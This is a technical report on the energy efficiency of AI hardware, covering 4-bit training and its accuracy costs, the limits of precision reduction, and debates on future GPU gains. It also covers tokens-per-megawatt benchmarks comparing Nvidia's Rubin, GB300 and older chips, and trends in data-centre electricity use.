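Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying large grids of numbers in linear layers. Nvidia ran most of these multiplications in 4 bits but kept the running sums in 32 bits. The attention calculations, the normalisation steps and the layers that convert between text and numbers stayed at 16 or 32 bits. The master copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, also stayed at 16 or 32 bits because each adjustment is too small to change a 4-bit number.

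Some linear layers also need higher precision. When Nvidia's researchers used 4-bit arithmetic for all the linear layers, training diverged, meaning the model got worse instead of better. The last few layers caused this. For the main experiment, they kept 16% of the linear layers in 16-bit arithmetic, most of them at the end of the network.

Three other techniques reduce the rounding error:

- **Random Hadamard transforms** mix groups of 16 numbers together before quantising, which spreads an outlier over the whole group. The software applies the same transform to both inputs of a multiplication, so that it cancels out in the product.
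- **Stochastic rounding** picks the upper or lower neighbour at random, with the nearer one more likely. It would round the 0.72 in the example up to 1 in 44% of cases and down to 0.5 in the rest, which averages 0.72. Nvidia uses this for gradients, the signals that tell the model how to change, because errors that always point the same way build up over a long run.
- **Two-dimensional scaling** gives each square of 16 × 16 weights one scale, so that the weights round to the same values when the model makes a prediction and when it learns from the result.

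The 16% of linear layers left in 16 bits would take 43% of the time on a chip that runs 4-bit arithmetic at four times its 16-bit rate, as Nvidia's GB200 does, assuming every linear layer does the same amount of work. The whole run would then be about 1.4 times as fast as Nvidia's 8-bit baseline, rather than twice as fast. On Rubin, where 16-bit arithmetic is relatively much slower, almost the whole advantage over 8-bit training would disappear. Nvidia suggests that 8 bits would also be enough for the sensitive layers, which would make a 4-bit run about 1.7 times as fast as one entirely in 8 bits.

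### Results of the training experiments

Researchers usually compare number formats by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Training in 8 bits instead of 16 changes the loss very little. Before training its V3 model in 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters (the weights and similar adjustable numbers), and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. DeepSeek then trained V3, which has 671 billion parameters, mostly in 8 bits.

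In 2025 Nvidia published the longest 4-bit training run up to that time, in which a model with 12 billion parameters was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss was less than 1% above that of an 8-bit model for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% above it at the end. The two models were nearly equal on benchmarks. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model. It did slightly better in mathematics and about three points worse in coding, a gap that Nvidia thinks may be noise.

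Work in 2026 has narrowed the gap. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. One was a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The biggest improvement came from changing how they quantised numbers in the learning step, mainly by replacing stochastic rounding with a method that also avoids bias but adds less error.

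| Experiment | Model size | Tokens | Baseline | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 8-bit | 16 billion | 1.3 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.25% |
| DeepSeek, 8-bit | 230 billion | 0.9 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.25% |
| Nvidia, NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit | just over 1.5% |
| Nvidia, NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | about 1.5% |
| Nvidia, MXFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | about 2.5% |
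| Agrusa and colleagues, NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, NVFP4 | 30 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.81% |

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, reports an even smaller gap. Adding a technique for handling outliers cut the gap from 0.94% to 0.59%.

Earlier work had shown that small models can do without high-precision layers in short runs, but larger models seem to need them. Agrusa and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer used 4 bits, even with their improved recipe. They also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens and that weaker recipes often looked better at first, so short experiments can mislead.

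These comparison runs are also small by current standards. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, around one seven-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Nvidia has since trained Nemotron 3 Super, published in March 2026, on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. The leading labs may have trained much larger models in 4 bits without publishing the results.

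### What a small loss gap costs

Closing even a 1% gap in loss can take much more training, because loss falls so slowly as training continues. Nvidia's comparison of the two 4-bit formats gives a rough estimate of how much more. MXFP4 ended one percentage point behind NVFP4 and needed 36% more training tokens to catch up.

At that rate, closing the gaps of 0.8% to 1.2% that Agrusa and colleagues report would take about 28% to 45% more training. If a 4-bit run is 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as an 8-bit one, the net gain is between zero and about a third. This estimate extrapolates from one pair of formats and one model size, and may be too pessimistic. The near-equal benchmark scores suggest that some of the lost accuracy does not matter in practice, and Nvidia's researchers could shrink the gap by switching to 16 bits for the last part of training. Still, 4-bit training probably saves much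 less energy than the doubling of peak FLOP per watt implies.

### Below 4 bits

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict such losses with a formula. They trained 465 small language models, most with 30 to 220 million parameters, at precisions from 3 to 16 bits, and checked the predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Lower precision turned out to have the same effect on loss as making the model smaller. For weights stored with P bits, a model with N parameters performs like one with an effective size of:

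**N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))**

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. Quantising the activations, the intermediate results passed between layers, multiplies the effective size by a similar factor.

The formula implies that each halving of the number of bits brings a smaller net gain than the one before. The net gain is the increase in speed that remains after enlarging the model to make up for the lost precision. The table uses an illustrative γ of 2.5 for both weights and activations and assumes that each halving doubles the rate of arithmetic.

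| Change in precision | Parameters needed for the same effective size | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 bits | 1.08× | 1.8× |
| 8 to 4 bits | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 4 to 2 bits | 2.1× | 0.95× |
| 2 to 1 bits | 2.8× | 0.7× |

Precision can be halved only twice more below 4 bits, to 2 bits and then to 1, and on these assumptions neither step would be worth doing. Kumar and colleagues likewise concluded that the race to train below 4 bits may be a mistake. But their models were small, and they rounded to evenly spaced integers without most of the techniques that now make 4-bit training work. Better methods could make 2-bit arithmetic worthwhile. Even if 2-bit and 1-bit models lost no quality, the two halvings would only quadruple efficiency, which equals about five years of growth at 30% a year.

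Low precision is easier to use when running a finished model than when training one, because developers can reduce the precision of the weights alone. Many train in 16 bits and quantise the weights afterwards. Kumar and colleagues found that this does more harm the more data a model was trained on for its size, perhaps because each weight then holds more information. Beyond some point, extra training data makes the quantised model worse. This matters because developers now train small models on far more data than they used to. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of training compute.

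Nvidia's Rubin chip has a new mode for weights of about 3 bits. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball explain in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (2026) that each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, and that 512 weights share a table. Each table value is 8 bits, so the total including the table is 3.125 bits per weight. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take 1,094 gigabytes in this mode instead of about 1,490 in MXFP4.

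The table can hold any eight values. If most of a block's weights lie close to zero, the software can put most of the table's values there, whereas NVFP4's spacing is fixed. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) takes a similar approach at lower bit widths and chooses the values with a clustering method called k-means.

The accuracy of Rubin's 3-bit mode is unknown. NVFP4 sets a separate scale for every 16 numbers, while 512 weights share each of Rubin's tables, so an unusual group of weights could lose accuracy. Ibarra and colleagues expect accuracy to depend on how well the software chooses the table, whether developers train the model to tolerate the format, and whether the sensitive layers stay at higher precision.

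The mode also doesn't speed up arithmetic. The chip looks up each weight and then multiplies in 8 bits, at half Rubin's peak 4-bit rate. The mode saves energy by moving less data, which helps most when a system serves few users at once and spends most of its time reading weights from memory.

### How much of past progress can happen again

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a well-known breakdown of earlier gains at the Hot Chips conference in 2023. The peak performance of a single Nvidia GPU had risen about a thousandfold in ten years, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100 of 2022. Dally divided this into four factors:

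| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 to 8 bits | 16 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 |

A processor instruction uses about 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic itself, according to lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania. A complex instruction, such as one that multiplies two small grids of numbers, spreads this energy over many operations, so there is little left to save. Hennessy's Stanford slides show that control circuits took up only 2% of Google's TPU v2, an AI chip from 2017, compared with 30% of an ordinary Intel processor core.

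The factor of two for sparsity was mostly theoretical. Ibarra and colleagues write that nobody used the feature, because developers would have had to prune and retrain their models. Rubin can now skip activations while a model is running, without retraining, but Nvidia has not published data on how this affects accuracy.

Dally's thousandfold rise is in performance per chip, and performance per watt rose less. Epoch AI lists the K20X at 3.9 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and its rated power was 235 watts. The H100 does 1,980 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second at 700 watts. Without sparsity, performance rose about 500 times and performance per watt about 170 times. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) similarly finds that better GPU performance has generally come with higher energy use and prices.

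Power per chip rose threefold, more than the 2.5-fold gain that Dally credits to manufacturing. By these figures, shorter numbers and complex instructions account for all of the improvement per watt. This probably understates manufacturing's contribution, since smaller transistors also made room for the circuits that execute complex instructions. But most of the decade's gain in efficiency clearly came from changes that designers cannot make again.

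### Dettmers and Fu on the future of GPUs

In December 2025 two specialists in efficient AI computing drew opposite conclusions from this history. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for work on quantisation, including widely used methods for running models using few bits per number. He argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that GPUs will no longer improve in any way that matters.

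Dettmers argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel, so memory takes up a growing share of a chip's area and energy. Designers could fit far more arithmetic units on a chip but could not supply them with data. According to Dettmers, performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and all improvements since then have come from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, then 8-bit and finally 4-bit arithmetic. Dettmers's own research identified the best low-precision formats, and chip makers have adopted them. Any further change would trade memory use against arithmetic speed. Dettmers expects better design of whole racks and data centres to keep helping, but only until 2026 or 2027.

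Rubin partly supports this. Its 3-bit mode is the kind of trade-off Dettmers described, and its 16-bit efficiency is no better than its predecessor's. But the claim that progress ended around 2018 is about cost and does not hold for energy. The V100 of 2017 already had tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, yet 16-bit operations per joule rose more than fivefold from the V100 to the B200. Rubin then roughly doubled 4-bit efficiency without using a shorter format.

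Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. Fu accepts that hardware has limits but thinks today's systems are nowhere near them. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often achieve only about 20% of their chips' peak rate, and running a finished model often achieves less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could use much of the remaining capacity. Fu also points out that existing models don't yet reflect what the newest hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips, before the largest clusters of new ones were ready.

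In a joint interview on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu added that AI agents can already help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how much of a chip's capacity a model uses. Few engineers can write them well, so agents could help models use more of that capacity sooner.

The two positions are compatible, because Dettmers is mainly concerned with how fast peak performance can rise and Fu with how far real systems fall short of it. Raising utilisation from 20% to 60% would triple the work each chip does, about as much as four years of hardware progress at 30% a year. On a fixed power supply the benefit would be smaller, because a busier chip draws more power. Developers could also make this gain only once, so it would delay the slowdown that Dettmers predicts without ruling it out.

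## Tokens per megawatt in benchmarks of running systems

A chip running a trained language model leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle, largely because it is often waiting for data. Tokens per megawatt can therefore rise far more than FLOP per watt if a new system moves data faster or better software reduces the waiting. In August 2026 Nvidia reported that its Rubin systems produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, the GB300, although Rubin's peak 4-bit operations per joule are only about 1.4 times as high.

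### How memory limits text generation

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, so the chips read the weights from memory once for thousands of tokens and their arithmetic units stay busy. During decode, it produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to read the weights again, along with the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far.

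SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, from a research firm that covers the chip industry, gives figures for a server with eight Nvidia B200s. Together the chips can read 64 terabytes per second from memory. GLM-5, a Chinese model, needs about 21 gigabytes of weights for each token when stored in 4 bits. For a single user, the memory therefore limits the server to:

**64,000 GB per second ÷ 21 GB per token ≈ 3,050 tokens per second**

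Even at that speed, the arithmetic units would be almost idle. Twenty-one gigabytes holds roughly 40 billion weights, and each weight takes about two operations per token, so the server would perform 2.4 × 10^14 operations per second. Its peak 4-bit rate is 7.2 × 10^16, which is 300 times as high.

Operators use more of this capacity by batching requests, so that the chips read the weights once and apply them to every request in the batch. In principle, this could serve 300 users with little more memory traffic than one user needs. The gain is smaller in practice because GLM-5 uses different weights for different tokens, so the chips have to read more weights for a larger batch. Each request also has its own key-value cache, which requests can share only if they start with the same text.

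These caches take up a lot of memory when AI agents work through long tasks. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) compared servers built from the B200 and from its successor, the B300, which has 50% more memory. Because the model's weights take up the same space on both, the B300 server had room for almost twice as much context, about 43 million tokens compared with 22 million. With 384 coding sessions running at once, the B300s had 91% of the context they needed already in fast memory. With about half as many sessions, the B200s had 73%, and fetched most of the rest from the server's slower main memory. When context is in neither place, the chips have to compute it again, which uses energy without producing any new text.

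This repeated work can make up most of a system's prefill work. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, which ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300s for eight hours. When the system kept context only in GPU memory, 60% of its prefill work repeated earlier calculations. Adding a shared store on flash drives multiplied output per GPU-hour by 3.7 on the same chips. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it probably chose a workload that shows the benefit well.

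The links between chips matter too, because the largest models are spread over many GPUs that exchange data for every token. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) combines arithmetic, memory and communication in Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. The index estimates how much of a fixed set of agentic work each chip could handle, relative to a GB300. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on this index, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The GB300's GPU has twice the rated power, so agentic capacity per rated watt rose about 12-fold, while 8-bit operations per watt rose by only a quarter. Part of the gain comes from the links, since nearly identical GPUs have about 1.9 times the capacity when Nvidia connects them in racks of 72 instead of groups of eight.

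The index is modeled rather than measured, and its result depends on the workload. An H100 has little memory left for context once it has loaded its share of a large model, so it is at a particular disadvantage on long agentic tasks. The gap would be much narrower on a small model with short prompts.

### Speed per user and total output

Larger batches raise total output but lower interactivity, the speed at which each user receives tokens once the answer has begun. Plotting total output against interactivity gives a curve for each system, and a tokens-per-megawatt figure corresponds to one point on that curve.

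Each GPU produces far fewer tokens when the system is set to answer users faster. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising interactivity about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut the output of each GPU to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

Results for Rubin in MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, show a similar range. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Rubin system handling 1,536 requests at once produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only 32 tokens per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens per second, and each user got 161.

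This shape makes a faster chip look better than its speedup alone would. Suppose a new chip completes every step in half the time on the same power. With the same batch size, each user's speed and total output both double. An operator who doesn't need the extra speed can enlarge the batch until users are back at the old speed. On SemiAnalysis's example curve, halving the speed multiplies output by about 2.7 on average, so total output at the old speed rises by a factor of 2 × 2.7, or more than five.

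The ratio can grow much larger near the high-speed end of the older chip's curve, where that chip can serve very few users. That ratio is correct for an operator who has to deliver that speed, but it is a poor measure of how much more work a fixed power supply could do at ordinary speeds.

### The tenfold claim for Rubin

In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave published the first measurements of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. The rack ran the model DeepSeek R1 and produced 10 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72, the equivalent rack from the 2024 Blackwell generation, at the same interactivity. CoreWeave says it used the main serving optimisations on both systems, including 4-bit arithmetic and multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens and then checks them together.

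Ibarra and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis the next day, found that the GB200 figure came from 2025, when software for that system was new. They compared the Rubin data with their own July 2026 results for newer software, all converted to output per megawatt of utility power for the whole system:

| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's lead over GB200 with 2025 software | Rubin's lead over GB300 with July 2026 software |
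|---|---|---|
| Low speeds, up to about 100 | under 3× at the low end | about 2× |
| 150 | about 10× | between 2× and 4× |
| About 200 | about 6× | about 4× |
| 300 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | 5.4× |
| 350 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | GB300 cannot reach this speed |

The tenfold gain holds only at one speed and against year-old software. Rubin's 5.4-fold lead over GB300 also calls for caution, because it is measured at 300 tokens per second, the highest speed GB300 can reach. The article's opening gives 5.4 as the lead over GB200, which seems to be a mistake, since its later analysis compares Rubin with GB300 at a speed GB200 cannot reach.

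At 300 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt. It used about 10 joules per output token, compared with roughly 56 for GB300. Rubin's cost advantage is somewhat smaller than its power advantage because, by Ibarra and colleagues' estimate, a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour to own and run and a GB300 GPU costs $2.36.

The twofold lead at ordinary speeds is close to the difference in hardware efficiency. Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300's GPU and about 1.6 times the rated power, so it can move about 1.7 times as much data per joule. The larger leads at higher speeds fit the steep part of the curve, where a moderately faster system can serve many more users at a given speed.

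CoreWeave's data have limits that could bias the result either way. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified the data, which came from an engineering sample, a rack built before full production and not networked to other racks. Rubin's software was also at an early stage. DeepSeek R1 is small by current standards, and each test request was a single 8,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer. Ibarra and colleagues expect larger models and longer tasks to favour Rubin, which has more memory bandwidth than its predecessors.

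### The thirtyfold claim for agentic coding

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis released the test that Ibarra and colleagues wanted to see. The benchmark, AgentX, is built from 393 recorded sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Quilici and colleagues explain that the software replays these sessions with their original timing, including the pauses while an agent runs a program or waits for a search. In the tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, half the requests had more than 88,000 input tokens and half had fewer than 413 output tokens. Most of each prompt repeats earlier text, so a system's performance depends heavily on how much context it can keep.

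On the same day, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported that Rubin delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 on this workload. Nvidia took the measurements itself, running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second for each user, and SemiAnalysis has yet to review them. The measurements did not include the work of Rubin's companion processors in running the agents' tools.

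At a similar speed on DeepSeek R1, Rubin's lead over GB300 was only two- to fourfold. Rubin's chips did not change between July and August, so most of the difference between this lead and the ratio of 30 must come from the workload, the software, or both. Longer contexts add memory traffic to every step, which would lower the top speed GB300 can reach. The ratio of 30 suggests that GB300 was close to that limit at 160 tokens per second, but Nvidia's announcement does not confirm this.

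A partial check followed in November, when MLCommons published its first round of MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark of coding and office tasks that also tests whether the model's answers are still correct. Nvidia (2026) reports that Rubin produced more than 10 times as many tokens per kilowatt as GB300 on the very large model Kimi K3, while giving each user at least 50 tokens per second. The gain across three models was 5 to 10 times. MLCommons had verified the GB300 results but not yet those for Rubin.

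The details behind the Kimi K3 result show how differently the two systems were working:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power (kW) | 100.9 | 60 |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |

GB300 was handling one request per GPU, while Rubin was handling 32. With so little batching, GB300 gained almost nothing from sharing its weights between users. Poorly tuned software may have been partly responsible. In August, Quilici and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X gave better performance per dollar than GB300 on Kimi K3 over part of the range, which would be surprising if GB300's software had been well tuned.

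The power figures, however, may understate Rubin's lead. GB300's 60 kilowatts come to 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, below the chip's 1.4-kilowatt rating, while Rubin's figure is 3.15 kilowatts per GPU, above its chip's 2.3-kilowatt rating. If GB300's total exceeded its chips' combined rating by the same proportion as Rubin's, the ratio would be about 17 instead of 11.

MLPerf's more conventional tests show smaller gains. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that Rubin had up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300 in the September 2026 inference round. If both systems had the same number of GPUs, that is about 2.3 times the throughput per watt of rated power. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a 95% lead for Rubin, apparently on DeepSeek R1, which is about 1.2 times per watt on the same basis.

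The gain in training was also modest. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to twice the training performance per GPU, which is again about 1.2 times the performance per rated watt. Training benefits less from faster memory because it processes large batches and depends more on arithmetic. Koparkar also reports that Rubin leads on AgentX and on AgentPerf, a similar benchmark from the analysis firm Artificial Analysis, but gives no figures for either.

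An operator with a fixed power supply who replaced GB300s with Rubin could therefore expect about twice as many tokens on short requests at ordinary speeds. On long agentic tasks with very large models, the operator could get ten or more times as many, at least until GB300's software improves. For training, early results suggest a gain of about a fifth.

### How much the workload changes the result

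A second comparison, with more mature software on both sides, is between the GB300 and the H200, from Nvidia's older Hopper generation. The H200 has the same arithmetic rate and rated power as the H100 but more memory. The table shows how much more the GB300 delivers per megawatt than the H200. The AgentPerf figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, and Nvidia reports the other three benchmark results.

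| Measure | GB300's lead over H200 |
|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per rated watt | 1.3× |
| AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | up to 15× |
| AgentPerf, agents served at once | 24× |
| InferenceX, fixed-length requests, DeepSeek R1 | up to 40× |
| AgentX, Kimi K3 | about 80× |

The lead over the H200 varies from 15 to 80 times across the benchmarks, even though every row compares the same chips. Quilici and colleagues say the H200 does poorly because it lacks the memory to serve many users of a large model and because engineers have done little to tune Kimi K3 for Hopper chips. The second reason reflects a choice about which hardware to tune for, so the 80-fold lead is partly due to less software work on the older chip.

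All the benchmark gains in the table are well above the gain in peak arithmetic. Even the lowest supports the finding of Epoch AI's index that, since Hopper, agentic output per watt has risen about ten times as much as 8-bit operations per watt.

Absolute figures are less reliable than ratios between systems. In AgentPerf, GB300 scores 61,400 agents per megawatt and 57.5 per GPU, which implies more than a thousand GPUs per megawatt, or 0.94 kilowatts each. If each GPU drew its full rated 1.4 kilowatts, a megawatt would power only about 700 of them, even without counting cooling and the rest of the facility. A site planned around the benchmark's figure could run short of power.

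Most of these benchmarks divide output by the power a system is supposed to need. MLPerf has an optional test that measures power during the run, but few companies use it. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that only two organisations submitted power results in September 2025, and only Lenovo did so for data-centre equipment. The published gains per megawatt therefore depend heavily on estimates by chip makers and analysts.

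### Software gains on the same chips

Comparing successive MLPerf rounds separates software gains from hardware gains. In April 2026, Nvidia reported that GB300 systems produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens on DeepSeek R1 as in their first submissions six months earlier, with the same hardware and power. Nebius achieved this gain, which The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* attributes purely to software optimisation. The article also warns that each chip maker highlights the tests that suit its products. By September, new software had brought a further gain of up to 1.6 times. The two factors may come from different tests, so it is not safe to multiply them.

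New hardware sometimes contributes much less. For GLM 5.3, with each user receiving 135 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis lists 14,234 tokens per second per chip for GB200 and 16,586 for GB300. The GB300 produces 17% more tokens but also has a 17% higher rated power, so output per watt did not improve at that speed. In this case, an operator with a fixed power supply would have gained more by updating the software than by replacing the chips.

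Software also explains part of the tenfold claim for Rubin. At 150 tokens per second, Rubin's lead over GB300 with current software is probably about threefold, midway between the measured leads at 100 and 200. The remaining factor of about three comes from the year of software work and the step from GB200 to GB300. Rubin should also improve as its software matures. Ibarra and colleagues note that Rubin can run programs written for Blackwell, whereas engineers had to rewrite their programs when Blackwell replaced Hopper.

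Today's systems have not reached the limits of these gains. With 8-bit weights, GLM-5 reads 42 gigabytes from memory per token, so eight B200s could serve one user at about 1,500 tokens per second before memory bandwidth became the limit. SemiAnalysis measured 494 tokens per second with TileRT, software that turns the whole model into one continuously running program. The best conventional software reached 136 at 8-bit precision. Most of the shortfall comes from delays in starting thousands of small programs and passing data between them. Faster memory doesn't remove these delays, since the time to begin a read has not improved from one generation to the next.

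TileRT's extra speed does not mean more tokens per megawatt. It serves one request at a time, and on longer prompts it handled 160 tokens per second per GPU, counting both input and output, while a GB300 system serving 12 at once handled about 240. The speed benefits users who want fast answers, such as people talking to a voice assistant. To get the most work from a fixed power supply, an operator would use large batches wherever users can wait.

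### Power capping and site management

Operators can also install more chips than their power supply could support at full load. A data centre normally reserves enough power to run every chip at its rating, but chips rarely all reach it at once. When demand rises, operators use software to limit the chips' power, which is called power capping.

Koparkar reports that Nvidia's system for doing this, DSX MaxLPS, allows up to 40% more GPUs within the same megawatt budget. It adjusts power for single GPUs, racks and workloads. The 40% figure is for the number of GPUs, not tokens, and the gain in output depends on how much power the chips were using before.

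If the original chips were leaving enough of their reserved power unused, the additional ones could run at full speed and output would rise by 40%. If they were already running at full power, every chip would have to slow down. Each could then draw only 1/1.4, or 71%, of its former power. The energy per switch falls with the square of the voltage, and a slower chip can use a lower voltage. In the ideal case voltage falls in proportion to speed, so power falls with the cube of speed:

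**speed of each chip: 0.71^(1/3) ≈ 0.89**

**total output: 1.4 × 0.89 ≈ 1.25**

The site would then do 25% more arithmetic on the same power. Real chips gain less, because they cannot lower their voltage very far and part of their power goes to leakage and memory. If the voltage could not fall at all, power would fall only in proportion to speed, and the extra chips would add no arithmetic throughput. Decode slows less under a power cap than training does, because a chip waiting for memory loses little speed when its arithmetic units slow down.

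Ibarra and colleagues note that Rubin can use coolant at 45 degrees Celsius, so a data centre designed for it could also save power by doing without chillers. They left this saving out of their comparison because most sites have to accommodate several kinds of hardware. If removing chillers lowered the peak overhead for cooling and electrical losses from 40% to 20%, a site could run about 17% more equipment on the same supply.

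Power management and better cooling help when electricity is scarce, but their gains cannot be repeated with each new generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres already use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so using the rest would raise their energy use only once, by a quarter to two thirds.

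## Energy use in deployed data centres

Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres rose by 550% while their electricity use rose by 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours). This is the closest precedent for AI growing on a fixed power supply. The figures come from an estimate that Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2020, as summarised by co-author Koomey (2020) in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. They measured computing by the number of virtual machines, programs that each behave like a separate computer and can share one physical server.

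Computing per unit of energy rose about sixfold, or 25% a year. This nearly kept pace with data-centre computing, which grew by about 26% a year in the 2010s. AI chips have improved at least as fast, so electricity use is rising now because demand is growing faster, not because hardware progress has slowed. The computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew by 160% in the year to mid-2026.

### Which of the old savings are left

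*How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) gives three reasons why data centres' energy use stayed flat for years. Manufacturers made servers and storage drives more efficient, operators used virtualisation to run many programs on one server, and most computing moved to large cloud data centres with much better cooling.

| Saving | Change, 2010 to 2018 | What is left for AI |
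|---|---|---|
| Server energy for a given amount of computing | down by a factor of 4 | Continues with new chips |
| Number of servers per workload | down by a factor of 5 | Uncertain |
| Facility energy relative to computing equipment (PUE) | down 25% | Under 15% |

These savings overlap. A more powerful server can host more programs, for example, so the same saving probably appears in both of the first two rows. Multiplying the savings together would therefore give a 27-fold gain instead of the sixfold gain that Masanet's team found.

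Better cooling can save little more energy. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that US facilities serving AI had an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.145 in 2024. This means that cooling and electrical losses added only 14.5% to the energy the computing equipment used over the year, although the overhead is higher at peak times.

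Virtualisation saved so much because ordinary servers used to sit idle most of the time while still drawing power. AI operators could make a similar gain only if their servers are often idle, and the evidence on this conflicts. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that operators build enough capacity for the busiest hours, so servers that run finished models do little at other times. Smith and colleagues therefore assume that these servers will average only 20% utilisation in 2030, and that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. Idling would then account for at least 44% of the energy these servers use. They acknowledge that they have little verifiable data. Google measured its own machines and found that idling accounted for about a tenth of their energy use. Epoch AI's estimate that AI sites typically run at 60% to 80% of capacity also suggests much less idling than Smith and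 colleagues assume.

If the low utilisation figure is right, operators short of power could do far more work at quiet times by running training experiments or other tasks that can wait. This would be a one-off gain, like the one from virtualisation.

### How the trend broke

US data-centre electricity use stayed at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, according to Data Center Dynamics, and then began to rise. Berkeley Lab (2025) attributes the growth since 2017 largely to AI servers. The table combines Berkeley Lab's figures with the 2026 update by Smith and colleagues.

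| Year | US data-centre electricity (TWh) | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 58 | – |
| 2018 | 76 | 1.9% |
| 2023 | 176 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 192 | 4.7% |
| 2028 (projected) | 464 | – |
| 2030 (projected) | 649 (range 521 to 843) | 11.8% |

The update also revised the figures for earlier years slightly downwards, so growth from 2023 to 2024 was 14%, more than the table suggests. Smith and colleagues project growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026.

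Ordinary computing also contributed to the rise in energy use. The number of servers in US data centres rose from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, and only 4.2 million of the 2024 total contained AI accelerators. In the earlier period when energy use was flat, the number of physical servers worldwide had risen by just 30% in eight years. Efficiency gains were therefore no longer offsetting the growth of ordinary computing either.

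Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that demand for AI could outpace efficiency. According to the *Science* paper, known improvements could absorb one more doubling of computing after 2018. Computing doubled about every three years in the 2010s, whereas AI capacity has recently doubled about every nine months.

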